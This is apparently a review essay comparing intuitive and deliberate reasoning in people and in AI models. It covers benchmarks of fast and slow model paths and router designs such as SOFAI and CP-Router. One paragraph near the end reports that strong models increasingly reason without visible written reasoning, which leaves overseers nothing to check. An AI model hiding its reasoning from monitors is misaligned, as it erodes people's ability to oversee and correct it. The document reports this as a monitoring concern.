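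De Neys also thinks the evidence for exclusivity is weak. Early studies found that people who gave the supposedly deliberate answer took longer and scored higher on ability tests, and that time pressure made such answers rarer. Later replications often found small effects or none. In a meta-analysis of cooperation experiments, limiting deliberation raised the share of generous choices by only about 3%.

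De Neys's solution is to let intuition produce more than one answer. Uncertainty is greatest when the competing intuitions are about equally strong. Deliberation starts when uncertainty rises above a threshold and stops when it falls back below. Because the comparison is intuitive, people don't have to deliberate about whether to deliberate. The rat model described earlier also relies on uncertainty, but it puts the less uncertain controller in charge, while De Neys uses uncertainty between two intuitions to trigger deliberation. His account also fits the lower confidence of people who give the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, since a weaker intuition for the right answer could have caused their doubt. It also implies that someone with one strong, wrong intuition and no competing one will not stop to think.

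Several psychologists replied that their field had already studied the switch. Newman and Thompson (2023), in *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, pointed to Rakefet Ackerman and Valerie Thompson's 2017 framework for how people monitor and control their own reasoning. Ackerman and Morsanyi (2023), in *We know what stops you from thinking forever*, described one of its main concepts, the feeling of rightness that accompanies the first answer to come to mind. To study it, researchers ask people for a first answer, have them rate how right it feels, and then let them reconsider. The rating predicts how much people rethink. The two accounts are compatible, since competition between intuitions could weaken the feeling of rightness.

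Ackerman and Morsanyi's objection about stopping is more serious. Under De Neys's rule, deliberation lasts as long as uncertainty stays above the threshold, so a person who can't resolve a question would think about it forever. In Ackerman's model, people stop when their confidence reaches a target or when they reach their time limit. The target falls as time passes, so an answer that seemed too doubtful at first may be good enough a minute later. People who reach the time limit may say "I don't know" rather than give an answer they don't trust. They can also ask for help, which De Neys's rule doesn't cover.

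They also object that the threshold can't fully explain how long people reason, because instructions, time pressure, knowledge, anxiety and a person's taste for thinking all affect it. Children and novices may have no intuitions to compare on an unfamiliar problem, and in that case a rule that relies on competing intuitions can't be applied. Ackerman and Morsanyi acknowledge that feelings of rightness are often biased too, so their alternative explains when people rethink better than it explains whether they should.

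### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when a quick judgment is likely to be right. They expected to disagree, since Klein had spent his career studying skilled intuition and Kahneman had spent his studying the errors of intuition, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular, meaning that the signs a person can observe have stable links to what happens next, and the person must have learned those links through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

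Klein's research on fire commanders shows what intuition can do when these conditions hold. The commanders usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed or replaced it only if they foresaw a problem. They drew on patterns learned over more than a decade of experience. Nurses in newborn intensive care units could likewise detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how.

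As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell how each would perform. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Paul Meehl's 1954 review of about 20 studies found that simple statistical formulas beat human forecasters, mostly clinical psychologists, in almost all of them. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Real experts may recognize the limits of their knowledge, but people without expertise don't, and they can feel just as sure.

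In the retrieve-or-calculate experiments, each practiced problem always had the same answer, and people saw the correct answer after each attempt. Familiarity with a problem was therefore a good sign that a person could retrieve its answer, until the experimenters switched an operator or hid the answer.

### One system or two

The studies so far contrast quick and deliberate thinking but don't establish that separate systems produce them. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that two-system theories were conceptually unclear and that the evidence for them was weak. Critics also point out that the features that supposedly distinguish the systems, such as speed, effort and awareness, don't reliably occur together.

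In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) had 128 people each make 60 choices between two stocks, using predictions from four experts whose past accuracy was shown on the screen. They told 67 people to decide intuitively and as fast as possible, and 61 to reflect and take their time. The group told to reflect took longer (9.2 seconds against 5.6) and made the statistically best choice more often (91% against 87%).

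They then compared four models of how people combine the evidence. In three, people follow explicit rules, such as trusting the most accurate expert or adding up weighted predictions. In the fourth, a network adjusts the activation of all the evidence and both options together until they are consistent, and people choose the option with more activation. The network settles quickly on clear cases and produces high confidence. This model predicted response times and confidence better for the reflective group than for the other group, the opposite of what we would expect if reflection had moved people to step-by-step rules. It was the best model for 59% of people across both groups, and the mix of best models did not differ reliably between the groups.

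One process with different settings could therefore produce both intuitive and deliberate choices of this kind. The experiment had enough people to detect a medium-sized shift in strategy but could have missed a smaller one. Forst and Glöckner acknowledge that an untested model might fit as well, and that tasks with demanding sequences of steps might involve different processes. They never repeated a task, to keep people from relying on remembered choices, so the result provides little evidence about how people choose between recalling an answer and working it out with pencil and paper.

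Defenders of the distinction reply that critics are attacking the wrong features. Evans and Stanovich hold that deliberate thinking is defined by its use of working memory and by the ability to reason about imagined situations separately from beliefs about the real one. On their view, speed, effort and correctness often go with one kind of thinking or the other but don't define it, so a fast correct answer or a slow wrong one doesn't refute the theory. Forst and Glöckner accept that the instructions in their experiment may have changed how carefully people checked their decisions without engaging the kind of reasoning Evans and Stanovich describe.

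## How quick answers and long reasoning compare on the same tasks

Researchers can run a problem through a language model's fast and slow paths separately and score both answers. This is harder to do with people, because a person's intuitive answer influences the deliberate one that follows. Slow reasoning is usually more accurate, but the margin varies widely between tasks, and on some tasks the fast path does better.

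### Decisions without written reasoning

*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 models on a benchmark of 92,125 questions from 268 public sources. Each question requires a decision, such as whether a message is phishing, whether a code change fixes a bug, or which of three energy commodities will rise most in price. The model must give a probability for every option.

Ten of the 30 models are decision models, which return the probabilities in a single pass and write no text, so they are System 1 models in Roitman's sense. The other 20 are language models. Chen and colleagues switched off reasoning in these where they could, and ran the five that always reason, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at the lowest effort level.

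They judged the probabilities with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each option and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). On a yes-or-no question, putting 90% on the right answer scores 0.02, an even split scores 0.5, and putting 90% on the wrong answer scores 1.62, so lower is better. These are results on the 87 tasks that ask for a judgment about a fixed input:

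| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Median time per request | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 72.6% | 0.349 | 0.32 s | $0.05 |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B (decision model) | 73.0% | 0.343 | 0.23 s | 316 GPU-seconds on the researchers' own hardware |
| GPT-6 Luna (fast language model) | 71.2% | 0.461 | 1.28 s | $0.14 |
| GPT-6 Sol (stronger language model, reasoning off) | 77.4% | 0.340 | 1.45 s | $2.83 |
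| Claude Opus 5.5 (reasoning model) | 81.1% | 0.232 | 2.29 s | $10.38 |

The two decision models slightly beat GPT-6 Luna in a quarter of the time or less. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate of all 30 models but cost about 70 times as much as Luna. Reasoning doesn't account for all of its lead, because the models also differ in other ways. GPT-6 Sol scored 77.4% without reasoning, while xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 77.5% with reasoning and wrote 765 tokens per request.

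Opus's lead over Jev also depends on the kind of task. The next table gives accuracy in percent, ordered by the size of that lead.

| Kind of task | Jev | Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 | Opus minus Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 44.1 | 43.8 | 49.2 | 61.6 | 17.5 |
| Structured data, tables and logs | 78.7 | 83.0 | 77.3 | 95.2 | 16.5 |
| Code | 65.9 | 68.9 | 66.4 | 82.0 | 16.1 |
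| Subjective judgments | 69.7 | 68.0 | 69.0 | 79.6 | 9.9 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 81.9 | 80.0 | 75.3 | 91.6 | 9.7 |
| Judging AI output | 68.4 | 68.4 | 67.1 | 77.8 | 9.4 |
| Professional domains | 70.6 | 70.0 | 71.3 | 79.5 | 8.9 |
| Routing | 64.5 | 66.5 | 62.2 | 72.3 | 7.8 |
| Text classification | 73.0 | 75.1 | 72.4 | 79.7 | 6.7 |
| Dialogue | 73.2 | 73.5 | 71.9 | 76.5 | 3.3 |
| Filtering, grouping and ranking records | 75.3 | 77.1 | 73.1 | 77.7 | 2.4 |
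| Retrieval and matching | 77.0 | 76.7 | 75.2 | 78.8 | 1.8 |
| Safety and moderation | 86.7 | 85.1 | 86.5 | 86.2 | −0.5 |

The decision rule from earlier turns these gaps into prices. Opus costs about one cent more per request than Jev. If each request holds one question and costs the same for every kind of task, Opus is worth using on structured data when a right answer is worth more than about 6 cents, and on retrieval when it is worth more than about 57 cents. For safety and moderation it isn't worth using at all, since it was no more accurate than Jev. (These figures ignore the two extra seconds.)

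The routing tasks include predicting whether a model answered a question correctly and whether a small model's draft needs a stronger model. Even Opus got only 72.3% of these tasks right, so fast models make many mistakes in routing itself.

System1-Arena doesn't measure how familiar each question is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many of the sources are public and several years old, so models may have seen some of the questions in training. Most of the forecasting questions concern events or prices from 2026, so models are less likely to have seen the answers, and the decision models did worst on these questions. But forecasting was also the hardest task type for 25 of the 29 models with results, including Opus, so the low scores may reflect difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. Separating the effects of difficulty and unfamiliarity requires deliberately altered problems, such as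 arithmetic with changed rules.

### What reasoning does to confidence

A low Brier score can come from good calibration, good discrimination, or both, so it doesn't show by itself that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. There is more direct evidence that Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, was overconfident without reasoning. Its accuracy of 73.9% was slightly higher than that of the best decision models, but its Brier score was 0.474. It gave its chosen option a probability of at least 99.9% on 87% of questions, and given its overall accuracy, it could have been right on at most about 85% of those. A cascade with a threshold of 0.80 would escalate at most 13% of questions, although about 26% of the model's answers were wrong.

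Reasoning can widen the gap between confidence and accuracy. Chen and colleagues had four open models reason for up to 2,048 tokens and read their answer probabilities after cutting the reasoning off at several lengths. All four became more accurate with more reasoning, and three overtook Jev. Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.6%, but its average confidence rose from 81.4% to 97.4%. The gap therefore grew from 11 to 22 points, and the Brier score worsened from 0.391 to 0.430. A system that called a larger model only when this confidence was low would rarely call it.

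Cutting reasoning off after 128 tokens sometimes gave worse results than no reasoning. DiffusionGemma fell from 69.7% to 56.3%, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B lost 4.6 points. The interruption probably caused most of the loss. Even with an empty reasoning section, DiffusionGemma's reasoning prompt scored 13.5 points below its ordinary mode without reasoning, because models given this prompt often tried to continue reasoning where the answer should begin. Qwen3.8-27B lost 2.1 points in the same test. These results suggest that a fast path that uses an empty reasoning section, like the one in *Beyond Speedup*, can understate how well a model performs without reasoning.

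### Long tasks and moving worlds

A model can make the right decision at one step and still fail over a sequence of steps. System1-Arena includes 138 interactive environments, such as web shopping, customer service, coding, robotics, games and driving. At each step, a program describes the state in text and lists the available actions, the model assigns them probabilities, and the program carries out the most probable one. Chen and colleagues also tested single steps separately, using recorded sessions.

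Jev, Decision-2.0-Vega-27B and the language model Qwen3.5-9B all scored 67.8% on single steps from recorded sessions. In the full environments they succeeded 17.4%, 26.5% and 5.7% of the time, respectively. The four weakest decision models succeeded at most 3.1% of the time, and the best result was Gemma-4-31B's 32.9%. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate in the full environments because a wrong action changes every later state, while a recorded session returns the model to the correct path at each step. Jev and Decision-2.0-Vega-27B left about 13% of the step questions unanswered, which counted as wrong, while Qwen3.5-9B answered all of them. The two decision models were probably right on nearly four in five of the questions they did answer.

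OpenAI's Decisions API allows a cleaner comparison because it runs the same model as GPT-6 Luna and returns only probabilities. It answers in 0.14 seconds instead of 1.28, has a slightly better Brier score, and is 2.6 points less accurate on the fixed-input tasks. In the interactive environments, it succeeds 16.9% of the time, compared with 22.9% for Luna.

Jev's results on the fast path varied widely by environment. It completed 91% of the telecom support tasks and clicked the right buttons on simple web pages every time, but it never booked a flight on a mock website or beat a chess program at its weakest setting. It resolved 40% of the problems in a coding test where the correct fix appeared among several wrong ones, and 12% in a harder version where another model proposed the actions and Jev had to steer it toward a fix.

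Most interactive benchmarks pause while the model decides. In System1-Arena's real-time mode, which covers Atari games, the shooter Doom, driving and a drone, the world keeps moving for as long as the model usually takes to answer, while the previous action continues. In a world that advances 30 steps a second, a model that takes 0.3 seconds would act on information nine steps old, and one that takes 2.3 seconds would act on information 69 steps old. An action chosen by a slow path could therefore be out of date, even if it was the best one when the model started reasoning.

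Speed alone wasn't enough for Jev, which got through a roundabout in 70% of its real-time attempts but lost every game of Pong 21–0. Chen and colleagues list separate real-time scores only for Jev, so it is unclear how much a faster model gains from its speed. They also did not test any frontier reasoning models in the interactive environments, so the low success rates don't show that reasoning would have fixed the problem.

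### Tasks where reasoning lowers accuracy

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, all now at least a generation old, on three sets of theory-of-mind problems. They compared five pairs of related reasoning and non-reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, or Qwen3 with its reasoning on and off. On ToMBench, which covers many kinds of mental state, the reasoning model scored higher in all five pairs. On ToMATO, which uses conversations between characters, it scored lower in all five. On HiToM, which asks about beliefs nested up to four deep (such as what Ann thinks Bob thinks Carol thinks) and includes characters who deceive others, it scored lower in three.

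OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on HiToM at its lowest effort level and 69.3% at its highest, but effort level made little difference on the other two sets. When Gong and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens, it scored 70.6%, compared with 48.1% for unrestricted reasoning and 55.8% for none. Asking non-reasoning models to work step by step also helped, raising DeepSeek-V3's score from 66.5% to 72.3%.

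Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation backfires on complex social problems, but some of the apparent failures of reasoning may be unfinished responses, which stopping the reasoning early would prevent. They limited output to 2,048 tokens for every model where they could. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, or very roughly 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, which is close to the limit. If the limit also applied to o3, it was far below the 25,000 tokens that OpenAI advises new users to reserve.

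On the HiToM questions that nest beliefs four deep, a router that always chose correctly between answering with and without reasoning would let Qwen3-32B get 146 right, compared with 107 if it always reasoned and 97 if it never did. The model answered 58 correctly both ways, 49 only with reasoning and 39 only without it. A real router would gain less, partly because some of the answers that were correct only one way were probably lucky guesses.

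A wider comparison of small models found that "thinking" models, which are trained to reason at length, were more accurate on four of six benchmarks than "instruct" models, which are trained to follow instructions without long reasoning. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models with three to nine billion parameters. They collected 15,282 responses on the six benchmarks, three of which included images, and had GPT-4o label the errors and habits in each response.

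Much of the thinking models' advantage came from recovering from errors. When a response to a mathematics problem contained at least one reasoning error, thinking models still reached the right answer 40.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for instruct models. On two image benchmarks, thinking models did better because they made fewer errors instead. When a response contained no detected error, both kinds of model were right 96–99% of the time.

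On LogiQA2, a set of logical reading problems, the instruct models scored higher than the reasoning models (58.4% against 54.1%). They skipped necessary steps more often (34.2% of responses against 20.3%), but these shortcuts tended to work. Nyandwi and colleagues attribute this to the task, which rewards quickly recognizing the form of an argument. Their explanation resembles the argument for routing by familiarity, although they measured how often the models skipped steps, not how familiar the problems were.

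Thinking models also expressed doubt much more often than instruct models, but among the text-only models, responses that voiced uncertainty were right about 14 percentage points less often than those that didn't. Responses whose certainty matched the strength of their reasoning were right 99.6% of the time, against 20.0% for the rest, though GPT-4o saw the correct answer while labeling, which may have exaggerated this gap. Thinking models produced these well-matched responses no more often than instruct models did.

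The style of reasoning also affects accuracy, even when the answers used in training don't differ much in length. Ziabari and colleagues trained models toward intuitive or deliberate answers and tested them on 13 benchmarks. On one set of arithmetic word problems, the deliberate version of Llama-3-8B scored 94.4%, the original model 90.7% and the intuitive version 77.2%. The order reversed on commonsense questions. On StrategyQA, the intuitive version scored 68.2%, the original 67.6% and the deliberate version 60.9%.

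Under this training method, the intuitive version gained at most 1.4 points over the original on any of the five commonsense benchmarks, so the result mainly shows that a deliberate style can hurt performance. The way answers are scored may also explain some of the deliberate model's lower scores. When asked what a kindergarten teacher does before nap time, it answered "encourage quiet behavior", which is reasonable but not what most people would think of. The expected answer was "tell a story".

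### Errors that appear only with reasoning

An average improvement can hide questions that reasoning gets wrong. *Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Tencent's Hunyuan-7B, on 6,828 school science questions with reasoning on and off.

| Result | Qwen3-8B | Hunyuan-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | 85.31% | 62.60% |
| Right only with reasoning | 10.91% | 20.45% |
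| Right only without reasoning | 1.05% | 7.50% |
| Wrong both ways | 2.72% | 9.45% |

Compared with always reasoning, a perfect router would raise Qwen3-8B's accuracy only from 96.2% to 97.3%, but it could save a lot of computation on the 85% of questions the model got right both with and without reasoning. It would raise Hunyuan-7B's accuracy from 83.1% to 90.6%. As with the theory-of-mind results, chance may explain some of the differences, since a model can change its answer when given the same question twice.

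Zhao and colleagues sorted the errors that appeared only with reasoning into five types. The model might fixate on a minor detail, apply a correct rule where it doesn't belong, reason correctly but give the wrong final answer, rely on a false fact, or fail to choose between interpretations. The first two were prominent in both models, while false facts were more common in Hunyuan-7B. Because the model answered these questions correctly without reasoning, a check based only on the length or care of the written working could have favored the wrong answer.

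### When the starting material is wrong

Reasoning builds on what the model has recalled, read or seen, and may not correct mistakes in that information. Zhao and colleagues added short background notes to the science questions, some helpful and some false. Without notes, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 9.9 points. With two misleading notes, it raised accuracy by only 2.2 points, from 74.9% to 77.0%, and it lowered Hunyuan-7B's accuracy by 1.1 points. The models also produced longer reasoning with misleading notes than with helpful or irrelevant ones, perhaps because the reasoning had to reconcile the notes with the model's own knowledge. A system that allowed more reasoning whenever a model seemed to have difficulty would therefore use the most computation on questions where reasoning helped little.

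In *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite earlier studies in which long written reasoning weakened a model's attention to the picture. The model then relied more on expectations learned from text and could describe things that weren't there. They argue that another look at the image helps more than further written reasoning on questions about fine visual detail, and they trained a model to choose between the two.

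The evidence is less direct for missing knowledge. Nyandwi and colleagues found that using the right facts and framework for a subject was one of the habits most closely associated with right answers, but training models to reason at length barely made it more common. Longer reasoning can help a model recall a fact it has learned, but it can't reliably supply one it hasn't. A router would do better to send some doubtful answers to a search tool, or have the model look at the image again, than to send them all to slow reasoning.

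### Reasoning that leaves no text

Fewer tasks also need written reasoning now. Nyandwi and colleagues found that, on mathematics problems with images, thinking models led instruct models by 18.3 points at two billion parameters but by 1.7 points at 32 billion. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that the strongest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. As the ability grows, a router can send more problems to the fast path without losing accuracy, but people who want to check how the system reached those answers will have no written reasoning to read.

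## Systems built to choose a path, and their test results

A perfect router would have raised accuracy in several of these comparisons, but only because it was given the right path in advance. Real routers have to predict which path will succeed. Some base the prediction on how much experience the system has had with a problem, which measures familiarity directly. Most instead predict difficulty from records of which path solved which problems, or use the fast path's confidence.

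### SOFAI and its controller

Researchers at IBM and several universities modeled SOFAI (short for "slow and fast AI") on Kahneman's account of human thinking. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021) describe a fast solver that always runs first. It proposes a solution based on past cases, in a time that doesn't grow with the size of the problem, and gives a confidence level for it.

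A controller then quickly checks the fast solution and accepts it if the confidence is high enough, or if too little time or memory remains for anything else. Otherwise it makes a more careful check, using past records to estimate how much better the slow solver would do and what resources it would need. It calls the slow solver only if the expected gain justifies them. The system stores whichever solution it uses, so the fast solver can later draw on the slow solver's solutions.

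This is the decision rule from earlier, with p_f and p_s estimated from past results. The 2021 design assumes that the system has met exactly the same problem often enough to estimate both numbers, and it doesn't deal with similarity between problems.

### Navigation

*Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) tested SOFAI on ten random 9 × 9 grids. The system had to reach a goal cell one move at a time. It lost 4 points for each move and 50 for each broken rule, such as entering a blue cell, and earned 10 for reaching the goal. The fast solver picked the move with the best past results from the current cell. The slow solver ran a psychological model of how people weigh options over time.

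The quick check passes a move on to the careful check if the system has made 200 or fewer moves from that cell, if the current route is going worse than usual, or if confidence is below 0.4. The confidence formula is

confidence = S((r − 0.5) ÷ σ)

S maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with S(0) = 0.5. Here r is the share of past moves from this cell that went the same way, and σ is how much the rewards for that move have varied. If the system nearly always makes the same move from a cell and always gets the same reward for it, its confidence in that move is close to 1.

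When σ is above about 1.2 points, the formula can't give a confidence below 0.4, whatever r is. One 50-point penalty in ten tries makes σ equal to 15, so the confidence test will rarely stop a risky move. The count of past moves, which measures only familiarity, probably has more effect on which solver is used. The careful check is also less strict than the 2021 description suggests, because it calls the slow solver whenever that solver has done even slightly better from the cell and enough time remains.

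Each system made 1,000 trips across each grid. At first SOFAI relied mostly on the slow solver, but after about 450 trips the fast solver was making more than half the moves. SOFAI's routes were about as good as the slow solver's and took much less time. The fast solver did badly on its own because it had only its own poor moves to learn from. Even inside SOFAI, its late moves earned less than the slow solver's.

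The test covers only repetition. The grid stays the same for all 1,000 trips, so a familiar cell is the same cell encountered again, and the system doesn't need to detect when a new problem resembles an old one.

### Planning from stored cases

*Fast and Slow Planning* (Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues, 2023) added that judgment. Its fast solver compares a new planning problem with every stored problem and returns the plan of the closest one, unchanged. The solver uses the similarity between the two problems as its confidence. One of the paper's measures, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of facts that two problems share by the number that appear in either. If two problems contain eight distinct facts in total and share six of them, their similarity is 0.75.

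Once the system has enough history, the controller multiplies the similarity by the average share of goals that the fast solver's past plans have met. It tries the stored plan if the result is at least 0.6. For example, if past plans met 70% of their goals, a similarity of 0.75 becomes 0.525, so the problem goes to the careful check. There the controller uses earlier problems of similar difficulty to estimate how long the slow planner would take. It also calculates how many of the new problem's goals a stored plan would meet, and by default it rejects any plan that meets fewer than half.

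The tests used two kinds of problem. In one, characters in two rooms must find out, or keep others from finding out, which way up a coin lies in a locked box. In the other, a mechanical arm rearranges stacks of blocks. The system had 90 seconds for each coin problem and 60 for each block problem, and the average times below count each unsolved problem as taking the full time limit.

| Fast solver | Coin problems solved (of 240) | Average time | Block problems solved (of 700) | Average time |
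|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (slow planner alone) | 149 | 42.7 s | 586 | 12.3 s |
| Random stored plan | 181 | 27.8 s | 587 | 12.2 s |
| Plan of the most similar stored problem | 222 | 14.5 s | 593 | 11.6 s |
| Language model trained on planning | not tested | not tested | 671 | 18.7 s |

On the coin problems, choosing a stored plan by similarity solved 73 more problems than the slow planner alone, in about a third of the time. Choosing a stored plan at random solved 32 more than the slow planner, so similarity accounts for the other 41. These counts overstate the fast path's success, because a problem counts as solved if the plan meets at least half of its goals, and the slow planner's plans always meet all of them. Judging by the average scores, the stored plans that the system used met only about two thirds of their goals.

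Similarity barely helped with the blocks problems. It solved six more problems than a random choice, and the system met 79% of goals on average, compared with 84% for the slow planner alone. The trained language model was a much better fast path for these problems, though it made the system slower on average. Its confidence comes from its token probabilities, not from similarity.

Using the fast path more often can also hurt the system later. When Fabiano and colleagues had the fast solver use the higher of two similarity scores, it supplied 115 coin plans instead of 86, but the system solved only 197 problems. They explain that the slow planner ran less often and so left fewer new solutions to reuse.

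### Similarity as help for the fast path

*A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring* (Khandelwal, Pallagani and colleagues, 2024) uses similarity differently, to pick worked examples for a small language model, Mistral-7B. Graph coloring means coloring the points of a network with a fixed number of colors so that no two linked points match. The system looks for stored graphs with similar measurements, such as the number of points and links, and adds those graphs and their solutions to the model's prompt.

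Similarity helps the fast path here, but a program chooses the path by checking the coloring. It accepts the coloring only if every link joins two different colors. Otherwise it sends the model a list of the wrong links and prompts it again, up to five times, before calling an exact search algorithm. The check takes little compute and its result is certain, a combination that is rare outside puzzles and formal problems.

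On graphs of 20 points, half of them impossible to color with the colors allowed, this system succeeded 39% of the time within 200 seconds. The earlier version of SOFAI managed 25%, the language model alone 23%, and the search algorithm alone 3%. However, the program can't check a claim that a graph is impossible to color, and Khandelwal and colleagues counted such claims as successes whenever they were true. The system solved only 7% of the solvable graphs of 20 points and none of those with 30 points or more. Always replying "not solvable" would have scored 50% on the mixed sets, more than any of these systems scored on graphs of 20 points or more. The results therefore provide little evidence that the router chose well.

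### Copying what worked for the nearest neighbors

Many routers for language models also consult past cases, but they store scores instead of solutions. A nearest-neighbor router converts each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that questions with similar content get similar lists. It finds the stored questions closest to the new one, looks up which models answered them correctly, and picks the model with the best record. If the small model failed on eight of the ten closest questions and the large model solved them, the new question goes to the large model.

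The router finds similar stored questions, then chooses a model based on how difficult each model found them. The basic version doesn't account for familiarity, because it finds ten nearest neighbors even for a question unlike anything in storage. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) suggests that the router be cautious or use a fallback when the neighbors are unusually far away, and treat its choice as uncertain when they disagree about which model works. Distance measures familiarity, while disagreement measures how well the neighbors predict difficulty. In the paper's tests, nearest-neighbor routing matched or beat more complex learned routers and ran 13 to 14 times faster. When the test questions came from a different mix than the stored ones, it lost 2.63 points, compared with 6.67 for the complex routers.

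Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, compared 21 routers on five collections of questions, each with its own pool of models. In the main comparison, they ignored prices and measured only how often the chosen model was right. Nearest-neighbor routing averaged 76.95%, and the best router averaged 77.01%. On average across the five collections, the top five routers were within 0.22 points of each other. Even the best was 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router, depending on the collection.

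In their own collection of nine models, the best routers scored 68.4%, while a perfect router would have scored 82.7%. Little of that gap is luck, because the perfect router still scored 81.7% when they asked each model every question ten times and used the majority result.

Lu and colleagues' explanation is that routers mostly learn which models are strong in general, not which model suits a particular question. In the nine-model collection, 14% of the questions were answerable by at most three models, and these questions produced 65% of the gap. More training data, larger embedding models and further training together improved eight routers by only 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues conclude that the question alone may not contain enough information, and suggest also giving the router part of a model's attempt.

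*VDAR-Router* (2026) compares written analyses of what makes each question difficult, rather than the questions themselves. Such a router might separate the two bat-and-ball puzzles if the analysis showed that one needs only a subtraction.

### How near is near enough?

A stored answer is safe to reuse only if the new question is close enough to the old one, and none of the designs so far can guarantee this. *LAWS* (Magarshak, 2026) proposes storing lightweight computations, each with a radius around it. A question inside a radius gets the stored computation, and a question outside every radius goes to the full model, whose output can become a new stored case. The radius is calculated from a limit on how much the model's output can change when its input changes by a given amount, and that limit comes from the model's weights. If the limit is valid, it guarantees that a question inside the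 radius won't have a very different answer from the stored one.

The case for LAWS rests on proofs, but its definition of distance is a problem for them. The distance between two texts is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the opening words they share. Two texts with no shared opening get a distance of 0, and the distance grows as the shared opening gets longer, so the rule as defined treats unrelated questions as the closest. The projected energy saving of about tenfold assumes that stored computations handle 90% of questions.

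### Memory or look-up, by popularity

Before reasoning models existed, *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used familiarity to decide whether a model should answer from memory or search for documents. It took its questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and measured familiarity by the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Models answered questions about popular subjects fairly well from memory, and retrieved passages greatly improved their answers about obscure ones. The paper's method, Adaptive Retrieval, therefore searches only when the subject's popularity is below a threshold.

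Page views estimate how often a subject appeared in the model's training data, and they can be used without access to the model. They can mislead when a question asks for an obscure fact about a famous person, or when a person became famous only after the model was trained. In both cases, page views are high but the model may not have learned the answer.

Always searching can also hurt accuracy, as misleading notes did in Zhao and colleagues' science tests. Later work with reasoning models mostly uses signals from the model itself rather than outside measures like page views.

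### Routers that read the fast path's output

*CP-Router* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) chooses between an ordinary language model and a reasoning model on multiple-choice questions, based on how many options the ordinary model finds plausible. The researchers first run the ordinary model on practice questions with known answers and record the probability it gives each right option. If the designer accepts a 20% error rate, the router sets a cutoff that at least 80% of those probabilities reach, and treats any option at or above it as plausible.

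Suppose the level is 0.25. If the model gives the four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, only the first is plausible, and the router accepts it. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05, the first two are plausible, and the question goes to the reasoning model. The method guarantees that the plausible set contains the right answer at least 80% of the time on questions like the practice ones. This is an average over questions, so a lone plausible option doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of being right.

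The number of plausible options did track which path was better. On a set of Chinese chemistry questions, the ordinary model averaged 1.17 plausible options per question and scored 82.1%, compared with 71.8% for the reasoning model. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it averaged 3.26 plausible options and scored 25.2%, compared with 44.0% for the reasoning model.

Across six benchmarks and two pairs of models, CP-Router used 6–23% fewer tokens than the reasoning model alone, and its accuracy ranged from 1.9 points lower to 1.8 points higher. In some cases a plain probability threshold does nearly as well. On elementary mathematics with one pair, accepting any answer with a probability above 0.7 scored 92.1% and saved 20.8% of the tokens, while CP-Router scored 92.4% and saved 22.8%. CP-Router's practical advantage is that it sets its own error rate, so the designer doesn't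 have to find a good threshold for each task.

He and Feng give their controller more input, including the fast answer. They tested it on 5,000 math problems, half from the grade-school set GSM8K and half from a harder source.

| Method | Problems sent to slow path | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0% | 47.90% | 5 |
| Random choice | 8.2% | 46.76% | 518 |
| Lowest fast-answer confidence | 8.2% | 48.22% | 583 |
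| He and Feng's controller | 8.2% | 48.92% | 519 |

The controller was one point more accurate than always answering fast. It sent 410 problems to the reasoning model, which corrected 111 wrong answers but replaced about 60 right answers with wrong ones. Each additional right answer took about 50,000 tokens. Always answering fast scored slightly higher on He and Feng's own measure, which subtracts a penalty for token use from accuracy. They present the result as a setting for operators who care most about accuracy.

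The random row suggests that the slow path was weak. Sending a random 8.2% of problems to it lowered overall accuracy by 1.14 points, so the slow path was about 14 points less accurate than the fast one on those problems. Much of the controller's value therefore came from avoiding reasoning that would have turned a right answer into a wrong one. The test doesn't show what the controller would add to a strong slow path, because He and Feng report no result for reasoning on every problem.

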